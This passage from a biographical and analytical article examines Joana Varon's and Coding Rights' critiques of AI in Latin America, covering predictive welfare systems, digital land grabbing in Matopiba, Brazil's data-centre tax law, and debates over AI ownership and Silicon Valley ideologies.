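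Varon and Peña's main objection would apply even if the model's predictions were perfect. They argue that the system discriminated against poor girls and diverted attention from policies that would give them access to sexual and reproductive healthcare. They also ask, half in jest, why nobody has built a system to predict which rich young politicians will become corrupt. The question has a serious basis, because governments can obtain detailed data about the poor much more easily than about the rich. By their account, the programme nevertheless spread to other parts of Argentina, and to Colombia and Brazil.

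Varon and Peña describe such projects as data colonialism, a term for treating personal data as a raw material that is free to take. In their view, the extraction happens twice, when a country's elite classifies its own poor and when foreign companies use the project to improve their products in places where privacy law is weak. The comparison with colonialism has limits, because copying people's data does not deprive them of it the way colonisers deprived people of their land. But it explains why Varon and Peña care who owns the resulting system and who chose its categories, which an accuracy test would not address.

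*Not My A.I* (Varon and Peña, 2022), a discussion paper for the Carr Center, summarised some of the project's findings. Varon and Peña argue that these systems put the poor under surveillance, automate inequality, embed racism and patriarchy, supply large companies in rich countries with data and minerals, and help governments to cut social security. They also argue that efforts to make AI "ethical" or "fair" miss most of these problems by concentrating on transparency, accountability and data protection.

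The project deliberately studies systems likely to do harm. This is a sensible way to find out how harm happens, but it can't show what share of government AI in Latin America is harmful. A few of the charges are hard to test. One could check whether a system flags poor families more often than other families with the same problems, but whether it is "patriarchal by design" depends much more on interpretation.

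Varon also used human rights differently in this paper. In her work on internet protocols, she had asked engineers to consider the rights that everyone has. Now she and Peña wrote that human rights provide important goals but that "Rights are not universally accessed", so a critic must also look at who holds power. In her entry in the A+ Alliance's *Global Directory*, Varon also argues for judging AI by power relations as well as rights, and adds that critics should imagine alternatives.

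From 2022 to 2023 she belonged to the Latin American hub of f<A+i>r, a feminist AI research network. The A+ Alliance shares her aims but also backs new systems. One of its projects, AymurAI, was being tested with a criminal court in Buenos Aires to open up data from rulings on gender-based violence, so it examined the court rather than poor people.

### The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies

Varon's own attempt at alternatives was a card game. *The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies* credits Varon and Costanza-Chock with the concept, writing and coordination, and Clara Juliano of Coding Rights with the design and illustration. Costanza-Chock was then an associate professor of civic media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose co-design studio was a partner in the project. Microsoft's podcast *Just Tech* later introduced Costanza-Chock as research director of the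 Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI.

Coding Rights' *The Oracle for Transfeminist Technologies* is a card game that borrows from tarot, which the game's creators regard as an old technology for understanding the present and shaping the future. It has decks for values, objects, situations, and "bodies and territories", plus jokers. Players draw cards and invent a future technology that fits them. The values matter most, because most people discussing a new device start with what it does and consider its values later, if at all.

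Coding Rights traces the method partly to earlier exercises it helped design for bringing human rights into internet standards, and partly to a feminist writing workshop. Varon told Dingdingding that the cards and rules changed with every workshop. SUPERRR, which gave the project a fellowship, wrote in *The Oracle for transfeminist technologies* that the project aimed to open debates on algorithmic bias and AI to a wider public. Varon called imagination "a tool for revolution" in a July 2020 essay, which the Berkman Klein Center publicised in *The Future Is TransFeminist* (2020).

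Other researchers have since used the deck. *AI Future Envisioning with PLACARD* describes a session in which three participants each drew an object and a value. *AI Future Envisioning with PLACARD* (2024) reports these results:

| Object | Value | What the participant aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Guitar | Empathy | Unrestricted access to information |
| Wine | Autonomy | Alternative forms of economy |
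| Bicycle | Security | Diffuse power and diversified governance |

All three also had the same card from the "bodies and territories" deck, which said they carried stories of the bodies and places they inhabit. They interpreted the objects loosely, taking the guitar to stand for music, the wine for something delicious, and the bicycle for an electric bicycle or car.

The organisers had planned to leave out the situation cards, but added them after one participant asked, "What problem are we trying to solve?" They found that the cards made the exercise more engaging and purposeful. Values and objects alone give players too little direction, because a guitar and empathy could lead almost anywhere. Even with the situation cards, the participants produced political aims rather than designs. An engineer would still have to work out what a system for "diffuse power" does, who runs it and what data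 it needs. The game seems better suited to asking whether a technology should exist, which is the question Varon and Peña wanted governments to ask first.

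## Shared leadership and work on AI's environmental costs and ownership, 2024 to 2026

Varon's work with Paz Peña was mostly about how governments use AI. She later turned to the resources AI requires, including land, water, electricity and computers, and to who owns AI. She did part of this work with Mariana Tamari, who ran Coding Rights with her for a time.

### The directorship

Coding Rights' *Annual Report 2025* lists Varon and Tamari as co-executive directors in a core team of six. Tamari is a journalist who had worked for Folha de S.Paulo, Reuters and the Brazilian branch of ARTICLE 19. Coding Rights' *Mari Tamari* traces her work on technology to the free software movement in 2004 and mentions an earlier job at Coding Rights. It is unclear when the two began to share the post. Varon's author note in Dip, Varon and colleagues' *Democracia sob pressão* (2025), a collection from the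 Heinrich Böll Foundation, also calls her co-director and says she was a doctoral student in design and anthropology at the State University of Rio de Janeiro.

The shared directorship had ended by April 2026. The biography published with Tamari's *Between the algorithmisation of territories and the monoculture of data* (2026) describes her as a former co-executive director and a founding partner of a political communications consultancy. Varon now appears to run the organisation alone, since no source names a successor to Tamari. Varon's Coding Rights biography gives her title as "Founder Executive Directress" and mentions no partner, and the one for her June 2026 webinar also omits the "co-". Neither biography is strong evidence, because both may predate the shared directorship, and even the annual report sometimes calls her simply "executive director".

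### Land registration in Matopiba

TRAMAS is a research project on how the supply chain of digital technology and AI affects communities and their land. A coalition of feminist organisations and activists from Chile, Brazil and Mexico runs it and has published four case studies. Varon and Tamari wrote the Brazilian one, about digital agriculture in Matopiba, a farming frontier in the Cerrado savanna that covers parts of Maranhão, Tocantins, Piauí and Bahia.

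Land grabbing in Brazil is called *grilagem*, from *grilo* (cricket), because forgers used to put fake deeds in a box of crickets to make the paper look old. Tamari argues that the Rural Environmental Registry, known as CAR, has made a digital version possible. Landholders declare their own property boundaries, so someone can register public or communal land as private property while other people are living on it. Satellite images and automated checks don't catch this because they can't distinguish a community that has been there for generations from a recent invader who has cleared the forest.

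Under Brazil's 2012 Forest Code, an entry in the registry does not prove ownership. It still helps land grabbers, because banks require registration before lending to farmers, and an official record makes a false claim look more respectable. Tamari writes that such entries become financial assets and hide the deforestation behind them.

Her example is Gleba Tauá, a traditional community in northern Tocantins whose families have occupied the land for nearly a century. She says land grabbers are now using digital tools to force them out. She also describes drones that circle small farms and spray agrochemicals over homes, gardens and water sources.

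The data on Matopiba and Gleba Tauá came from a collaboration with Antônia Laudeci Oliveira Moraes, and TRAMAS as a whole relies on case studies and testimonies. These can show how a false registration works and how it affects a family, but not how common the practice is. Tamari's article doesn't count the overlapping registrations or compare the conflict with what came before the registry. The registry may have made land grabbing much easier, or it may mainly have added a new procedure for people who were already grabbing land.

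Little of the harm comes from AI. The registry is a database, a person makes the false declaration, and a drone can spray a garden under remote control. The automated checks are closer to AI, though Tamari doesn't specify whether they use machine learning. AI is more prominent in her discussion of "precision agriculture", in which sensors and predictive models help a few people manage thousands of hectares. If this makes large plantations more profitable, it probably also gives people more reason to steal land, but that is harder to show than a false entry in a registry.

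Satellite images don't show who has lived somewhere or for how long, so a better algorithm wouldn't solve the main problem. Tamari proposes redesigning public systems with the communities' participation, so that they map and protect traditional territories. If the communities' own boundaries were already in the database, a new claim over the same land would at least show up as a conflict. Her broader claim that drone fleets and big-data predictions are violent and mostly serve agribusiness profits is less convincing, because Brazil also uses satellite data to find illegal deforestation.

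### The submission on data centres

On 29 September 2025 Coding Rights responded to a Ministry of Communications consultation on a national policy for data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI and other online services. The annual report credits the submission jointly to Coding Rights and the Instituto Latinoamericano de Terraformación. Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026), the transcript of an August 2026 Senate hearing, names Peña as the institute's director. She may have contributed to the submission, but neither document shows whether she did.

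Coding Rights' *Contribuição para Tomada de Subsídios do Ministério das Comunicações* (2025) disputes that data centres bring many jobs. It cites Querétaro, Mexico, where each Microsoft data centre was supposed to create 100 direct jobs, but two sites together recorded only 17. The submission calls this a shortfall of 83%, but it would be about 92% if each site had promised 100 jobs, so either the promise or the percentage is wrong. Both figures support the same conclusion, though one Mexican case is a small basis for predicting employment in Brazil. The submission also says that construction jobs often go to specialised firms that move between projects.

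It demands that the government publish how much water and energy a data centre needs, how much public investment this requires, and how it affects prices, but it gives no estimates of its own. It also demands that households get priority over data centres in a shortage. On health, it cites a 2024 study by Han and colleagues, which found that the burden per person near large clusters could be up to 200 times that in less exposed places. That figure is an upper limit, not a typical value for people living nearby.

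The most practical proposal is a federal "environmental typology", which would set rules in advance on water, energy and pollution for each category of data centre. Peña testified that Chile has no category for data centres, so officials assess each one through secondary features, usually its stored diesel or its power lines. Nobody evaluates the total impact, and most projects go through a procedure in which public participation is optional. Residents then sue, which is expensive for everyone, including the company.

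Brazil has a similar problem. In an interview in Andrade's *Impacts of AI and data centers in Brazil* (2026), Cynthia Picolo of the research group LAPIN said that officials in Ceará had licensed a TikTok data centre as if it were a small, low-impact project. The centre is expected to use as much energy as 2.2 million Brazilians. Picolo also said that an expert review by federal prosecutors confirmed that the licensing was irregular.

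A typology would have to cover water and energy together. André Lucas Fernandes, who directs IP.rec, a research institute in Recife, told the same Senate hearing that closed-loop cooling saves water but needs enormous fans that run day and night. A rule that limited only water could therefore increase electricity use.

On sovereignty, Coding Rights argues in the submission that data centres are critical infrastructure and that tax breaks for foreign companies would make Brazil more dependent on those companies. It mentions Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance of Brazil's government and companies. Coding Rights wants Brazil to invest instead in public universities, free software and training in cybersecurity and computer engineering. It also wants government data to stay in data centres that the public sector runs, alone or with Brazilian companies.

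Public ownership would give Brazil more control over who can see its data. It would not by itself reduce water and electricity use, since a public data centre also needs cooling. Coding Rights doesn't give a cost for the public alternative, so it's hard to judge how much foreign capacity it could replace.

Two of its other requests continue Varon's earlier work. One is that any special zone for data centres have the consent of the people who live there, much as she and Peña had proposed for data. The other is that the state give communities technical help in consultations, because companies have far more money to spend on them. Fifteen years earlier, in her slides on the Marco Civil, Varon had worried that an online consultation would favour people with political strength.

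### The government's case and the new law

On 6 November, the Ministério das Comunicações (2025) called data centres essential to the growth of the digital economy and said it wanted to make Brazil a strategic hub. Supporters of tax relief argue that Brazil is the most expensive place in the world to process data, mainly because of its taxes on computers. If so, Brazilian companies have a good reason to process their data abroad, and that is hardly better for Brazil's sovereignty than processing it in a foreign data centre in Ceará.

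The government introduced the relief, called Redata, in September 2025 through a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect at once but lapses unless Congress approves it. According to the ministry, Redata would bring forward to 2026 benefits that a wider tax reform was already due to provide. This weakens one of Coding Rights' arguments. The submission quotes advice to US states to cancel their tax exemptions for data centres, but a state that gives up a tax indefinitely loses more than a country that drops it a year early.

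Congress let the provisional measure lapse without a vote and passed a bill in its place. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 278, de 2026* (2026) records the Senate's approval on 1 September 2026 and President Lula's signature on 15 September. Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil* sets out the terms. The law suspends several federal taxes on equipment, whether Brazilian or imported. In return, companies must:

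- get all their electricity from renewable or low-emission sources;
- direct at least 10% of the capacity they install under the scheme to the domestic market, research institutions or government, or else invest an extra 10% of the value of the equipment in research;
- invest 2% of the value of the equipment in Brazil, with at least 40% of that going to digital projects in the North, Northeast and Centre-West.

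In those three regions, the 10% and 2% can fall to 8% and 1.6%. Picolo objected to the same terms in the earlier measure, saying the government was asking the least of companies in the most vulnerable places. At the Senate hearing, Rárisson Sampaio of the research institute Inesc argued that a renewable energy rule would change little because renewable power is already cheaper for such buyers in Brazil. MLex's *Brazil approves data center bill with tax incentives for foreign firms* (2026) reports that critics found the environmental safeguards vague, particularly for Indigenous and other traditional territories.

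By late November 2026, companies still couldn't use the scheme. A dispute between ministries over energy sources was delaying the decree needed to set its detailed rules, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Discussão sobre gás natural atrasa benefícios fiscais para data centers* (2026). The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's data center tax break is stuck in Brasília* (2026) adds that the decree was waiting for Lula's decision on natural gas and that the most valuable tax suspensions would soon expire. Before Lula signed the law, the industry ministry had warned that the tax reform due in January 2027 would limit the scheme's effect, as Ghirotto, Pupo and Fafá reported in *Antes de sanção, MDIC avisou que Redata teria efeitos limitados* (2026).

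Companies will probably keep building data centres even if Redata achieves little. Lins, writing for the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br, cites an official projection that new projects in three states alone will draw 2.5 gigawatts by 2037. The August hearing was about a separate bill to regulate AI data centres.

### The COP30 declaration

Coding Rights took the environmental argument to COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *COP30 Declaration* has six signatories, including Coding Rights, Peña's institute, IP.rec and LAPIN. They objected that the conference had promoted AI as a climate solution while paying very little attention to AI's own footprint. They asked countries to include data centres and AI supply chains in their national climate commitments. They also feared that poorer countries would plan their renewable energy around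 a few foreign technology companies instead of local people and industries.

The declaration cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030, to about 945 terawatt-hours, slightly more than Japan uses today. It also puts the digital sector's share of greenhouse gas emissions at 1.5% to 4%, but that sector includes much besides AI. The signatories doubt that efficiency will solve the problem, since cheaper computing can lead people to use more of it. They are less thorough about how AI could cut emissions, for instance by helping to run power grids. Counting data centres' emissions properly would make it easier to compare them with the emissions AI could prevent.

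### A federated AI commons

Coding Rights sees AI's environmental costs as partly a problem of ownership. It proposed a "federated AI commons" as its answer in a policy briefing for the G20 group of large economies. According to the annual report, which doesn't name the briefing's authors, Coding Rights and the Coalition for Digital Rights drew on the briefing in a 2025 article in Le Monde Diplomatique Brasil. They argued that a few companies in rich countries control data, infrastructure and computing power, which makes Latin America dependent in a new way.

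A commons is a resource that a community manages, and a federation joins independent groups under shared rules. In AI, this could mean that universities, public agencies and community organisations each keep their own data and models and share them on agreed terms, instead of all renting from the same company. The annual report doesn't cover who would own or pay for the computers.

Owning the computers is the hard part of a commons, because people can copy software and data almost for free, but two groups can't use the same chip at full capacity at the same time. Hardware also wears out or becomes obsolete. Peña told the Senate that AI data centres usually replace theirs every three to five years, so a commons would need a steady income as well as a founding grant. A commons looks most feasible for small models with a definite purpose, such as a speech tool for a language that large companies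 neglect. A loose federation would struggle to gather enough computing power in one place to train a model that could compete with the largest ones. If its members rented that power from Amazon or Google, they would govern the models but still depend on the companies they wanted to escape.

### "Bilhões de motivos" and Silicon Valley's ideologies

In March 2025 Varon gave a talk in Rio on the alliance between technology billionaires and Donald Trump's government. She expanded it into "Bilhões de motivos" ("Billions of reasons"), her essay in the Heinrich Böll collection. She begins by noting that the world's five richest people had all founded US technology companies, and compares their fortunes with the GDP of countries such as Chile and Norway. The comparison is vivid but not like for like, since a fortune accumulates over decades and GDP measures one year's output.

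Her main claim is that these men, whose companies used to lobby governments from outside, now either join the government, as Elon Musk did for some months, or trade informal favours with politicians. Their interests overlap with Trump's where both want less regulation, but diverge elsewhere, as Musk's quarrel with Trump showed. She does not claim that they have all become far-right. She also blames data protection laws, including Brazil's, for relying on a vague idea of consent that gave the companies a safe harbour.

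Varon explains the alliance through two ideas, longtermism and effective accelerationism. She describes longtermism as a philosophy that makes the distant future of humanity our main moral concern. In her view, this makes everyday human rights questions unimportant and leaves only existential risks, or threats to the survival of the species, as worthy of attention. Effective accelerationism, often written "e/acc", holds that people should develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible and without regulation. She spends much more time on effective accelerationism and calls longtermism largely self-explanatory.

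Some of the essay's harshest statements come from guests on IMAGINE, a Coding Rights podcast whose pilot episode appeared in 2025. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann said that effective accelerationism is comfortable with massive sacrifice and inequality, and that its foundations have explicit ties to far-right thought. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru discussed an article she wrote with Émile P. Torres, which traces the race to build human-level AI to the eugenics movement. Varon mostly reports these views, but she adopts Gebru's when she writes that a notion of accelerated efficiency "with eugenicist bases" unites the billionaires.

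The people she criticises would dispute much of this. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers she names, defines longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority, which leaves room for other priorities. Varon's description better fits "strong longtermism", a stricter view that MacAskill has also defended. Someone can also worry about existential risk without being a longtermist, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would violate the rights of people alive today.

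Accelerationists such as the investor Marc Andreessen reply differently. In a manifesto that Zimmermann attacked, he argues that technology is the main source of rising living standards and that slowing AI down will cause deaths. He also lists "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes. This is a problem for an essay that treats longtermism and accelerationism as closely related, since many longtermists want governments to restrain AI, while accelerationists want them to leave it alone. Varon has a stronger case against what companies did, such as Meta's loosening of its hate speech rules in 2025, because that case doesn't depend on what Meta's owner believes about the distant future.

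One of the charts maps the links between technology billionaires and their ideologies. According to a credit under it, Varon made the chart with help from Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic.

### Compost, seeds and science fiction

Varon ends the essay by calling on social movements to unite and build alternatives. She and Lucía Egaña Rojas explored what these might look like in a research project, "The Compost Engineers and Sus Saberes Lentos" (roughly, "the compost engineers and their slow knowledge"). It began with a manifesto, which they developed into an article for Branch magazine in 2025. They look to older technologies that help land regenerate for alternatives to the dominant idea of AI.

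The two also coordinated *Una Bolsa de Semillas* ("A Bag of Seeds"), a collection of 11 feminist science fiction stories from Abya Yala, an Indigenous name for the Americas. The contributors answered an open call and met online eight times in October 2024. Coding Rights produced the book with M.A.M.I. Musea, an imaginary museum of feminist resistance set in the year 3021. It printed 800 copies and then another 300, and the book was repeatedly among the best sellers at a Chilean bookshop. The title recalls an essay by Ursula K. Le Guin in which the great human invention is a container for gathering seeds instead of a weapon. Tamari cites the essay in her article on Matopiba.

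On 12 June 2026 Varon presented this work in a webinar, *Reenchantment Technologies*. In the webinar's abstract, she argues that European and North American science fiction magazines, then Hollywood and then Silicon Valley shaped people's idea of what counts as technology and made ancestral techniques look backward. The session used oracle cards and writing exercises to help participants imagine alternatives.

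She has a point that farmers who select seeds over generations are developing a technology, even if nobody calls it one. But compost and seeds do different jobs from most AI systems, so a ministry that wants to sort benefit claims or translate documents can't use them instead. They compete with AI more directly in Matopiba, where agribusiness sells sensors and predictive models as the solution to exhausted soil and pests, and small farmers already have other ways of dealing with both.
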